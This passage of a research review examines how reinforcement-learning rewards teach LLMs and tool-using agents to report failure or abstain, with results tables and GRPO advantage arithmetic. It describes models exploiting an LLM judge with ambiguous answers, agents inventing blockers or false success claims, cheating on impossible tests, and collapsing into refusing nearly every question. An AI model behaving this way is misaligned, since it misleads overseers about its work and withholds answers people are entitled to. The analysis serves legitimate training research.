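The easiest way to get failure reports into the training data is to ask for them. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B disclosed none of its Countdown failures by default and about 64% when the prompt told it to report them. This doesn't work for every model. In *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b didn't give up on hard Countdown puzzles even when instructed to admit what it couldn't solve. (Davidov and colleagues wrote a different paper with the same main title.)

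Supervised examples are more work but give the developer control over what a report looks like. Feng and colleagues made 135 failure examples by giving the model altered puzzles with unreachable targets and letting it make at least eight real attempts. They then kept a near miss and added a short, accurate admission, so the examples showed reports after genuine effort. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a 3B model on 4,600 examples before reinforcement learning in *Abstain-R1*. The examples for unanswerable questions showed the model abstaining and then identifying the missing information. They report that the model learned most of this skill from the examples, before any reward.

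Training a model on examples of abstention that aren't tied to real failures can make it considerably less accurate. In the mathematics experiments of Jha and colleagues, Granite solved 66% of the problems after reinforcement learning alone. When they fine-tuned it on examples with random abstentions before reinforcement learning, it ended with 35% correct, 26% wrong and 39% abstentions. The model learned to abstain, but it lost almost half its correct answers, and only 57% of the answers it did give were correct, down from 66%.

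They also tried a more sensible labeling, replacing the answer only where the original model had been wrong. After fine-tuning, the model abstained on about 60% of questions, and they conclude that reinforcement learning couldn't fix this. Their results support that conclusion for mathematics, where abstentions remained at 44% and only 21% of answers were correct. On the medical questions, however, abstentions ended at 8% when the reward for abstaining was −0.25, so excessive abstention isn't always permanent.

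In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as a tool-using agent on 5,000 recorded searches of Wikipedia. When 10%, 20% or 30% of the recordings ended in a refusal, the agent refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of test questions. The researchers count this as a failure because the refusal rate barely changed with the share of refusals in the training data. The result looks better as preparation for reinforcement learning, because at an 11% refusal rate, about 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain a refusal if refusals were spread evenly over the questions. The agent's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.5 points, but among the questions it answered, the share it got right rose from 53% to between 57% and 60%.

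Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also suppress refusals. After fine-tuning on recordings that contained no refusals, the agent refused no test questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning with ordinary 0-or-1 rewards on data in which up to 30% of the questions had no answer, and it still refused at most 1.8% of test questions. After the same training without the fine-tuning, the agent refused 52%. However, a similarly fine-tuned agent learned to refuse 24% of questions when every refusal earned 0.2. An agent that never refuses in a test may therefore still have a small probability of refusing, which a broader reward can increase.

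### Adding a refusal to every failure

Guan and colleagues put refusals into the batch during reinforcement learning itself. Their method, Hindsight Refusal Augmentation, rewrites the ending of each failed attempt as an admission of failure. They trained Qwen3 8B and 14B on Countdown puzzles with four, six or eight numbers, as single answers without tools. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each puzzle in the batch.
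2. A correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.
3. For each wrong answer, the program copies the attempt, cuts it off just before the final answer and inserts "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:". The model then writes a brief summary of its progress.
4. The program gives this copy a reward of 0 and adds it to the batch next to the original.
5. GRPO computes the advantages over the enlarged batch and updates the model.

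Inserting a report avoids the problem of rare reports. When the model has to sample a report itself, the learning signal contains the small factor $q$. An inserted report is always in the batch, so that factor drops out. This also makes the method partly supervised training, because the refusal comes from the program rather than from the model's own sampling.

The table gives the results for the 8B model in percent. The model trained only on Countdown, and Sudoku tests whether the behavior carries over.

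| Training | Countdown: correct / refused / wrong | Sudoku: correct / refused / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 / 13.9 / 26.4 | 46.9 / 10.6 / 42.5 |
| Correct 1, anything else −1 | 64.1 / 0.3 / 35.6 | 43.3 / 13.1 / 43.6 |
| Refusal 0, no added refusals | 62.7 / 0.5 / 36.8 | 44.6 / 12.1 / 43.3 |
| Refusal 0.5, no added refusals | 63.4 / 0.6 / 36.0 | 45.3 / 16.8 / 38.0 |
| Supervised examples only | 59.1 / 35.2 / 5.7 | 0 / 95.3 / 4.8 |
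| Refusal 0, with added refusals | 61.0 / 37.2 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 36.6 / 17.1 |

With added refusals, the model gave almost no wrong answers on Countdown and far fewer on Sudoku, while solving about as many puzzles as before. Without them, a reward for refusing had no effect on Countdown, even at 0.5. Supervised training alone worked on Countdown but made the model refuse nearly every Sudoku puzzle. That comparison may be unfair because supervised training used a learning rate 80 times higher.

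Guan and colleagues say the reward failed on its own because there were too few refusals to reinforce. Their figures only partly support this. The untrained 8B model refused 13.9% of Countdown attempts in the main test. At that rate, about 90% of groups of 16 attempts would include a refusal if refusals were spread evenly. The 14B model started with a lower refusal rate, 7.9%, yet the same reward of 0 raised it to 24.6%. The training prompts may have drawn fewer refusals than the test did, something besides scarcity may have limited the 8B model's refusals, or the results may reflect chance. The published figures average over eight responses per puzzle, not over repeated training runs, and disclosure in Feng and colleagues' experiments varied greatly between runs.

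### Whether the added refusals encourage lazy reports

Adding a refusal to every failure sounds like an invitation to give up, but the arithmetic of GRPO limits the danger. Suppose a group contains $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers. The program adds $w$ refusals, and each of them has the advantage

$$\frac{w-c}{c+2w}$$

before group normalization. This is positive only if the model fails more often than it succeeds. On a puzzle that it solves in 12 of 16 attempts, an added refusal has an advantage of −0.40, so training discourages refusing. If it solves 4 of 16, the advantage is +0.29, and if it solves none, +0.50. The attempt threshold is still 0.5, as the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 imply. The additions also taper off on their own, because an attempt that the model itself ends with a refusal doesn't get a rewritten copy.

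However, training reinforces refusals on a puzzle that the model solves 40% of the time, and many people would call such a refusal lazy. Correct answers have a larger advantage than refusals, so the model can still improve. But if it starts refusing most of the time first, it will make fewer attempts from which to learn the solution. A puzzle that is too hard at the start of training might have become solvable later if the model had kept trying.

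The results so far show little laziness. On Countdown, the 8B model with added refusals had a solve rate 3.1 points lower than the model rewarded only for success, and a refusal rate 36.8 points higher. If the models were otherwise alike, roughly one in 12 of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, Guan and colleagues' scores imply that the trained model refused about 19% of the time, while its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The 14B model lost 5.9 points on Sudoku, but it lost 7.1 when trained on success alone, so the added refusals probably didn't cause the drop.

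Countdown is a favorable test because the model can calculate the value of its own expression and see that it misses the target. An agent that sees an error message can also tell that it failed, but one that can't tell whether its work succeeded may learn to refuse too broadly. Every added refusal follows a full failed attempt, so the method never directly shows the model an example of giving up at the start, but nothing in the reward prevents it from stopping earlier. On puzzles with eight numbers, the model trained with added refusals averaged 6,156 tokens per response, compared with 7,042 for the model trained without them. Guan and colleagues count this as efficiency, which it is on puzzles the model can't solve, but responses would also get shorter if the model gave up too early on puzzles it could solve.

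The larger concern for agents is that nobody checks the inserted report. The summary after "Here is how far I got" earns the same reward whether it is accurate, vague or invented. For example, an agent might fail to submit an expense because it didn't refresh a slow page. The method would reward a message blaming a broken form over a false claim of success, and the agent would learn to write lazy reports with made-up blockers. A developer could avoid this by adding reports only on tasks with a known blocker, such as a tool removed on purpose, and naming that blocker in the report. But the agent would then get no examples of admitting that a task is beyond its skill.

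## When the model learns to give up on everything

Rewarding failure reports can also teach a model to report failure on tasks it could have finished. Zhang and colleagues observed this in tool-using agents, and a very small reward was enough to cause it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In each attempt, the agent could use a search tool for up to 20 turns before it had to answer or reply "not enough information". A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and a refusal a fixed amount. Some runs started from the original model ("from scratch") and others from a version fine-tuned on 5,000 recorded searches.

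The table gives percentages averaged over three test sets.

| Start | Payment for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| From scratch | 0.1 | 0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| From scratch | 0.2 | 0 | 92.1 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Supervised | 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 55.9 |
| Supervised | 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 | 64.9 |
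| Supervised | 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 19.3 | 70.8 |
| Supervised | 0.6 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 14.1 | 75.0 |
| Supervised | 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 | 74.7 |

When the agent was trained from scratch, a reward of 0.05 for refusing made it stop answering. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but that term usually means that a model finds an unintended way to raise its reward, and here the reward went down. An agent that refuses every question gets 0.05 per question, while the agent trained without a reward for refusing would have gotten about 0.49 under the same rule. The attempt threshold was only 0.05, so an ideal agent would have refused almost nothing.

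After the supervised start, the agent responded more sensibly to the credit for withholding an answer. Raising the credit from 0 to 0.2 removed 6.4 points of correct answers and 16.3 points of wrong ones, so about 28% of the withheld answers would have been right. An ideal agent would have withheld only answers with less than a 20% chance of being right. At the next three increases, 19%, 37% and 60% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, each at or just below the bottom of the expected range. The agent withheld slightly too many answers at the smallest credit and slightly too few at the larger ones. With a credit of 0.2, the agent trained without credit would have scored slightly higher (0.55) than the one trained with that credit (0.54).

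Refusal rates also didn't follow difficulty across the test sets. With a reward of 0.2 for refusing, the agent refused 40% of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA but only 20% in MuSiQue, even though MuSiQue was harder. The agent trained without that reward had answered 59% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly and 39% of the MuSiQue questions.

### Why a tiny payment can take over

Group normalization is a likely cause of the collapse. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight reports failure and earns a small positive reward $a$, while the other seven fail and earn zero. The report's reward is $7a/8$ above the group's mean, and the standard deviation is $a\sqrt{7}/8$, so its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$ however small $a$ is. A correct answer that is the only success among eight attempts also gets $\sqrt{7}$, so training reinforces the report as strongly as it would a rare success.

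The size of the reward for a report matters only when the same group contains a success. With one success, one report with a reward of 0.05 and six wrong answers, the advantages are about +2.64, −0.25 and −0.40 respectively, so training discourages the report, but only weakly. It would take about eleven such groups to cancel the positive advantage a report gets in one group with no successes.

These opposing pushes create an attempt threshold of their own. Suppose the payment is tiny and reports are still rare, so that a group of $G$ attempts contains at most one. If $k$ of the other attempts succeed, the report's advantage is about $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, and if none do, it is $\sqrt{G-1}$. Averaged over $k$, the advantage is positive, and training makes reports more common, when an attempt's chance of success is below about 0.33 in groups of 4, 0.22 in groups of 8 and 0.14 in groups of 16.

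Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 attempts. On a question that their agent got right 10% of the time, training would have favored a refusal with a reward of 0.05 over an attempt with an expected reward of 0.10. This would explain why the result changed so abruptly when the reward for refusing rose from 0 to 0.05. It would also explain why the supervised start helped, since that agent began by answering 53% of questions correctly and rarely failed all 16 attempts.

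They didn't repeat the training without group normalization, so other causes remain possible. They had removed the KL penalty, and refusing takes much less skill than searching several articles. Their training also rewarded good citations, which the calculation leaves out.

### How refusals spread to easy questions

Normalization explains why an agent would learn to refuse hard questions, but the collapsed agent refused the easy ones too. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* contains a theory of how this can happen. Che and colleagues apply the calculation for rare failure reports to rare answers, with rewards of 1, 0 and $-\lambda$ for correct answers, abstentions and errors, and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. Let $m = p - (1-p)\lambda$ be the average reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right, $s = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ the probability that the model answers,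 and $v_0$ the starting value of its internal score $v$. Training changes $v$ in proportion to

$$s(1-s)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr] .$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second pulls the model toward the starting model. The factor $s(1-s)$ multiplies both, so both shrink once answers become rare.

The KL penalty pulls only weakly on a model that has almost stopped answering, even though the model has drifted far from where it started. Going from answering 99% of questions to answering 0.1% moves the model's score by only 11.5. With $\beta = 0.01$, that adds a pull of 0.115, which the factor of 0.001 reduces to about 0.0001. The total penalty for refusing everything is also limited. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, the KL is $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1, so a weight of 0.01 makes the penalty about 0.02 points per question. If the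 starting model averages less than −0.02 points, refusing everything is better than staying as it is. The reversed KL penalty, which averages over the starting model's behavior instead of the current model's, would grow without limit as answers disappeared, but the usual training method doesn't use it.

In this theory, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the average chance of being right is below the attempt threshold.
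- The model decides about all questions from a shared and limited internal signal, so caution learned on one question carries over to others.
- Abstaining is an action that the model takes during training.

Suppose half the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer, the other half have a 20% chance, and the penalty for an error is 4.5. The expected reward for answering is +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, an average of about −1.5. If the model could adjust its tendency to answer separately for each question, it would keep answering the easy ones. But it has one tendency for all of them, and the hard questions lower it. Once answers are rare, the factor $s(1-s)$ is close to zero, so the easy questions can barely raise it again.

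As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from −1.5 toward 0, quickly at first and then more slowly, so the training curve looks like ordinary improvement. A developer who also tracked coverage, the share of tasks the model answers, would see it fall.

Group normalization adds another distortion when answers are rare. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{7}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and the threshold for answering moves to 0.5. With a nominal penalty of 9, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −3 but an expected advantage of +0.53, so training encourages it. When answers become common in the group, the size of the penalty affects the advantage again, and training discourages them. Che and colleagues show that the answer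 rate on questions like this settles at a level determined by the group size. They also prove that a common remedy, discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, can't prevent the collapse, because each update becomes stronger but takes proportionally more attempts to produce.

### Collapse in trained language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions and no tools. They restricted the first word of each response to two options, one that began an answer and one that refused, so they could measure the exact probability of answering. They mixed easy and hard questions in training so that answering all of them lost points.

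On 500 separate questions that the 1.5B model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the collapsed model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had stopped it from answering without erasing its knowledge. In matched control runs that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. These runs didn't use group normalization, so a collapse can happen without it.

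By the end, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was nearly zero, as the theory predicts. A single run with a 7B model also collapsed by step 10, answered about one question in 10,000 for some 6,000 steps, and then recovered, with a median probability of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. Most of the experiments described here would end long before such a recovery, since the search agents, for example, trained for only about 90 steps.

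Che and colleagues proved their results only for simplified models, not for ordinary language models in which answers and refusals share all their parameters, although they used such models in their experiments. They tested one model family, designed the training mix to meet the first condition, and gave the model a fixed point at which to decide whether to answer or refuse. An agent can report failure at any step and in any words, often after seeing an error message. The theory identifies a danger for such agents, but nobody has shown that their training follows the same law.

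### Why other runs didn't collapse

The models that Wei and colleagues trained with the ternary reward kept answering, and so did those in *TIAR*. Che and colleagues see no contradiction. Both studies set the error penalty at 1, so the distortion that replaces the penalty with 1 has no effect. Their training questions may also have been easy enough that answering them all gained points. Where the questions were harder than that, a rising average reward could still be a sign of collapse.

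The published figures fit this account reasonably well. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Llama model was right on 53% of the questions it attempted when given web pages, so answering gained points on average. From memory it was right on 47%, so answering lost slightly on average, and after training it answered 55% of the questions.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the ternary reward on questions where answering clearly lost points. They trained two models, without tools, on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Llama 3.1 8B started with 39% right and 55% wrong, and ended with 35% right, 12% wrong and 54% abstentions. Qwen2.5-7B started with 23% right and 45% wrong, and ended with 12% right and 83% abstentions. In a Llama run with smaller batches, abstentions quickly reached 100%. A penalty of 1 therefore does not by itself stop a model from learning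 to abstain on everything. How often the model succeeds on its training questions seems to matter more.

Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to the groups from which a model learns when to abstain. Before training, most of the groups that mixed abstentions with other responses contained only abstentions and wrong answers. In those groups, abstentions get a positive advantage whenever the reward for abstaining exceeds the reward for a wrong answer. The trap can occur without the error penalty, which may be why it also affected the search agent, which received no penalty for wrong answers.

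### Payments that follow the success rate

If a fixed payment is too high for some questions and too low for others, a developer can make it depend on how well the model does on each one. Zhang and colleagues first measured the success rate $p$ on each training question, using an agent trained without any payment for refusing. They then set a base payment of

$$b = 1 - \max(p,\ 0.05)^{\gamma} .$$

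The exponent $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is called the "courage" factor. A smaller $\gamma$ lowers the reward for refusing and so encourages the agent to answer. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the reward for refusing a question is 0.45 if the earlier agent got it right 5% of the time or less, 0.24 if it got it right 25% of the time, and 0.13 at 50%.

A second step corrects for excess refusals. Let $\mu$ be the average base payment in the current batch, which the method treats as the expected refusal rate, and $\hat\mu$ the share of attempts that actually end in a refusal. The final payment is

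$$r = \begin{cases} b - (1+b)\,\dfrac{\hat\mu - \mu}{1-\mu} & \text{if } \hat\mu \ge \mu, \\[2ex] b + (1-b)\,\dfrac{\mu - \hat\mu}{\mu} & \text{if } \hat\mu < \mu. \end{cases}$$

It falls to −1 if the agent refuses everything and rises to 1 if it refuses nothing. To keep the reward from changing abruptly, Zhang and colleagues smooth the measured excess over several steps and round the result.

The table shows the results in percent, with the success rate at which attempting and refusing pay the same before the correction.

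| $\gamma$ | Break-even success rate | From scratch: correct / refused / precision | Supervised start: correct / refused / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 32.2 / 36.0 / 47.5 | 45.8 / 38.3 / 73.8 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 38.1 / 39.5 / 60.5 | 48.4 / 30.6 / 69.9 |
| 0.25 | 28 | 44.1 / 26.9 / 58.1 | 50.9 / 22.5 / 66.4 |
| 0.2 | 24.5 | 45.9 / 24.6 / 59.1 | 52.9 / 19.2 / 66.2 |
| 0.125 | 19 | 48.7 / 10.4 / 53.7 | 54.5 / 12.5 / 62.8 |
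| 0 | 0 | 49.3 / 1.7 / 50.0 | 55.2 / 1.2 / 55.9 |

None of the runs from scratch collapsed, which is the method's main success. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the agent with the supervised start answered correctly 2.3 percentage points less often than without a reward for reporting failure, and wrongly 15.7 points less often. Only about 13% of the withheld answers would have been right, compared with 28% under the fixed reward of 0.2. The two agents gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one with the adaptive reward answered correctly 4 points more often.

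The results behind the averages were uneven. Correct answers rose by 0.3 points on MuSiQue and 1.0 on HotpotQA but fell by 8.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. MuSiQue remained the hardest dataset, yet the agent refused only 14% of its questions and got 47% wrong. The reward depends on a success rate that the agent never sees, so the agent has to learn from its searches which new questions it is likely to get wrong. It apparently learned this better for some kinds of question than for others.

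### What the adaptive payment actually rewards

The justification for the formula contains a mistake. Zhang and colleagues compare $p^\gamma$, as the expected reward for attempting, with $1-p^\gamma$ for refusing. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the two are equal when $p = 0.5^5$, or about 0.03. Since the method treats every success rate below 0.05 as 0.05, attempting would then always pay more. But the environment gives 1 for a correct answer, so an attempt really earns $p$. The agent breaks even where

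$$p = 1 - p^{0.2} ,$$

which is at about 0.245. The "courage" factor changes the payment for refusing and leaves the agent's chance of success as it was. A threshold near 0.25 may be perfectly reasonable, but it is about eight times as high as the comparison in the paper implies.

The correction changes the threshold again. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of answering each question in a batch correctly. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the base reward for refusing is 0.13, so every question is worth attempting. But the method's expected refusal rate is also 13%. If the agent refuses nothing, the reward for refusing rises to 1, which makes refusing better than attempting. The two earn the same reward once the agent refuses about 7% of the time. The correction therefore mostly controls the refusal rate, which can be adjusted through $\gamma$. This isn't necessarily bad for a search agent, which can use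 its refusals on the attempts where the search found nothing.

The control probably also explains why training from scratch is stable. With group normalization, shrinking the reward for a refusal from 0.45 to 0.05 changes little in a group where every other attempt fails, but making it negative discourages refusal instead of encouraging it. If the expected refusal rate is 20%, the reward for refusing the hardest questions becomes negative when the agent refuses more than about 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the correction with the same base reward for every question, so it isn't clear how much the individual success rates contribute.

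A batch-wide control could penalize an agent for the developer's choice of tasks. If a batch happened to contain many tasks blocked by expired sessions or missing tools, truthful reports would exceed the expected rate and each would earn less reward.

### Success rates within the group

*TIAR* calculates the success rate from the current group, so it doesn't need an earlier agent and the rate stays current during training. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers among the attempts that didn't abstain, the ideal reward for abstaining in its analysis is $1-2\hat p$. But using that reward directly makes the model learn less from correct answers on questions it rarely gets right. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the correct answer's normalized advantage is 2.12 under the ternary reward, which gives 0 for abstaining. Raising the abstention reward to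 0.67, as the formula requires, also raises the group's mean and spread, which lowers that advantage to 1.54.

The method therefore computes the usual ternary advantages, then adds $1-2\hat p$ to each abstention's advantage. In the example, the correct answer's advantage stays at 2.12, and each abstention's rises from 0.71 to 1.37. But in a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention's advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.65. This strengthens the push toward abstention that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse.

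The measured gains are too small to show whether this helps. The experiments trained on 656 questions for 20 steps, with one run per setting and no tools. Llama 3.1 8B trained with the adjusted reward had a better abstention F1 score than with the ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and better accuracy on 11 of 24, which is close to what chance would produce. Abstention F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. Cutting the added term to 0.3 of its size made both measures much worse, while 0.5 and 1 worked, but this pattern could easily come from differences between runs. The ternary baseline's average accuracy also varies, from 67.1% in one comparison to 72.7% in another.

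Gao and colleagues use a simpler rule. If any attempt in the group is correct, they consider the question solvable, and an abstention gets a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, an abstention gets 1. To keep the model from abstaining too early, they train in two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use ordinary all-or-nothing rewards and half use the new rule. In the second, all use the new rule. The table gives the results on Natural Questions in percent.

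| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 |
| Ternary | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| Two-stage | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

The two-stage method avoided the collapse, and both models gave more correct answers than before training. But Llama gave about a quarter fewer correct answers than it did with all-or-nothing training. Whether the method beats the ternary reward depends on how much an abstention is worth. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the two-stage method scores higher for Llama (26.0 to 23.4 per 100 questions) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). It does better for both models on the combined score that Gao and colleagues use, because that score penalizes abstaining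 on most questions.

The rule is also less adaptive than it looks. Abstentions and wrong answers get the same reward in a group with a success, and in a group without one, normalization removes the size of the gap between their rewards and keeps only its direction. A tiny fixed reward for abstaining, with nothing for wrong answers, would therefore produce practically the same advantages in every group. The rule has the same break-even points as that tiny reward, about 0.33 for groups of 4, 0.22 for groups of 8 and 0.14 for groups of 16. This means the developer's choice of group size determines how cautious the model should be, although group size has nothing to do with the harm an error does. Llama abstained on 57% of the questions with groups of 4 and 41% with groups of 8, as the calculation predicts. The calculation also predicts a further drop for groups of 16, but Llama abstained on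 42%.

This rule and the fixed reward of 0.05 for search agents give nearly identical training signals, yet one search agent refused everything, while Llama, trained on the rule from start to finish, abstained on 50% of the questions. Llama could already answer 39% of them, and its training kept a small KL penalty. Either might explain the difference.

Gao and colleagues also report that the trained model learned to exploit the language model judge that sorted its responses into correct, wrong and abstained. It wrote ambiguous answers, which the judge counted as correct if they contained the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The researchers stopped this by searching for fixed phrases such as "I don't know" before using the judge. An agent could exploit a judge in the same way with a closing message like "The expense should now be in the system, though I could not confirm it",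 and a phrase search would be less reliable there.

### Marking each answer as sure or unsure

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) train a model without making it choose between answering and abstaining. The model always answers and then adds "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. For each question, they sample ten responses and group the answers by meaning. If at least five responses give the same answer, those responses earn the confidence reward for saying "sure". A response whose answer appears fewer than five times earns it for saying "unsure", so two responses to the same question can earn the reward for opposite statements. A correct answer earns a separate reward, whatever the stated confidence.

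Since every attempt contains an answer, the model keeps learning to answer while it learns to express uncertainty. On the type of question used in training, Llama 3 8B rose from 48.8% correct to 59.4%, even with "unsure" answers counted as abstentions. R-Tuning, which fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, reached only 40.5%. However, R-Tuning scored 79.0 to the confidence reward's 74.3 on a measure that combines answering what the model originally knew with abstaining on the rest. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions that neither method trained on, the confidence reward also scored higher on that measure, 70.8 to 49.5. Che and colleagues propose a related remedy for collapse, which gives the model's stated confidence its own score.

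The weakness is that responses can agree and still be wrong. If nine of ten responses contain the same mistake, all nine earn the confidence reward for saying "sure". An agent could easily end all ten attempts at the expense form with the same false success claim, because it always takes the click on Submit as proof. Checking the agent's environment, for instance to see whether the expense is in the system, can usually provide better evidence than agreement between attempts. An and Xu tested only single answers.

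### Whether paying for failure discourages learning

Giving the most credit for reporting failure where the model is weakest could keep it weak, because a model that gives up early has fewer successes to learn from. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time when it tries, a group of 16 runs has a 56% chance of including at least one success. If it reports failure without trying in 90% of runs, that chance falls to about 8%.

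The search agents trained from scratch may be an example of this. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent refused 36% of the questions and answered 32.2% correctly. If the agent trained without a refusal reward had refused the same share at random, it would have answered 32.1% correctly. So either the rewarded agent had learned nothing about when to refuse, or it had learned to refuse well but become worse at searching. After the supervised start, the same reward raised precision from 56% to 74%. It seems safer to reward refusals once the agent has learned the basic skill.

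The experiments of Gao and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they used their rule from the beginning, without the exploratory first stage, Llama answered 50% of the questions and got 72% of those answers right. With the first stage, it answered 59% at the same precision. But when the whole first stage used all-or-nothing rewards, which give no credit for abstaining, abstentions vanished and never returned. Mixing these rewards with ones that credit abstention kept some abstentions available for the second stage. After this mixed start, training on questions that the model initially got right only 10% of the time worked about as well as training on the standard set, so rewarding abstention doesn't have to stop a model from learning on hard questions.

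It also matters when the developer measures the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues measure it once, before training with these rewards begins. At $\gamma = 0.2$, a question with an initial success rate of 5% keeps a base reward of 0.45 for refusing. Even if the agent improves to 40% on that question, refusing still has a higher expected reward than attempting it, before the correction for excess refusals. On a question that began at 50%, the agent needs only a 13% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. The scheme thus demands the most confidence on the questions that were hardest at the start, where the agent has the most to learn. Measuring success within the current group avoids the outdated estimate, but a run of eight failures can then make a difficult question look impossible.

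None of this does any harm on a blocked task, because more practice wouldn't restore a missing tool. But a blocked task and one the agent hasn't learned yet can have the same success rate. Sixteen attempts at the expense form may fail because the session has expired, or because the agent hasn't learned to use the date field. All three adaptive schemes would give the same reward for giving up in either case. Zhang and colleagues removed the questions that the model failed in every preliminary sample, since those contribute little to learning. That also removed the questions most likely to have "not enough information" as the right reply.

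## Paying only for reports that can be checked

A developer who creates the obstacle can tell a blocked task from one that the agent hasn't learned to do yet. If the developer expired the session on purpose, the agent gets credit for reporting "the session has expired and I have no password" but not for "the form is broken". In a copy of the task with a live session, any report of a blocker is false and can lose points. The agent then gains little by reporting a blocker without trying the task, so a truthful report can earn as much reward as a finished task.

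### Planting a fault in a solvable task

This kind of training needs pairs of tasks that differ only in the fault. Liu and colleagues built such pairs to test agents. In one pair, they created the fault by removing the only tool that could check a person's eligibility. In others, they made a search tool return an error on every call, made a GPS log inconsistent, or deleted the booking code that identified one email among several. The two versions of each task are otherwise nearly identical, so an agent can't decide from the style of the request whether to act.

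Cheng and colleagues applied their tool-removal method to 2,327 solvable tasks, using successful runs from three leading models, and obtained 1,036 blocked tasks. Human reviewers examined 283 of these and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. The rest show a weakness of the method, which is that all three models can choose a tool the task doesn't require. Some models also gave the right answer without the tools they needed, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the public datasets. If the reward depended only on the answer, these cases would count as successes.

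A planted fault can also break more than its designer intended. ImpossibleBench changes the tests of coding tasks so that no correct program can pass them, and an agent that passes anyway must have cheated. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the benchmark to study such cheating, had to drop 120 of its 696 altered software-repair tasks because the alteration had damaged the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. An agent that reported the damaged file would have identified a real blocker, but its report would not have matched the answer key.

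Some tasks that are supposed to be solvable also have faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a hidden test that requires the exact wording of a message, which the task description never mentions. When the tests reject every reasonable solution, all attempts earn 0. If the developer also penalizes failure reports on "solvable" tasks, an agent loses points for correctly stating that the requirements are incomplete. Cheng and colleagues remove most of this risk by using only tasks that some agent has already solved.

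Despite these errors, the solvable versions are necessary, because agents raise false alarms even when they aren't rewarded for them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models on tasks with tools and found that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials that had none.

### Agent training on impossible tasks

OpenAI used planted faults to train gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its 2025 GPT-5 release. According to the system card, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks without the necessary network or hardware access, or tasks too large for the model. In others, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool, made it return error codes, or removed an image that the user's question referred to.

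The trained model made fewer deceptive statements about its work than o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. The rate fell from 47% to 17% on coding tasks with an obstacle, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about missing images. In a sample representative of real use, an automated monitor flagged 2.1% of its responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's.

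This is the most direct evidence that rewarding honest admissions can work on agents with tools, but it compares two models that differ in many other ways. OpenAI's account of the training doesn't mention matching solvable tasks or a penalty for false reports, and the deception rates wouldn't show whether an agent gives up too easily. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking adds a measure of "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. An agent that keeps asking for permission it doesn't need resembles one that writes lazy reports, but no evidence links that behavior to the reward for admitting failure.

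### Evidence against an unchecked claim

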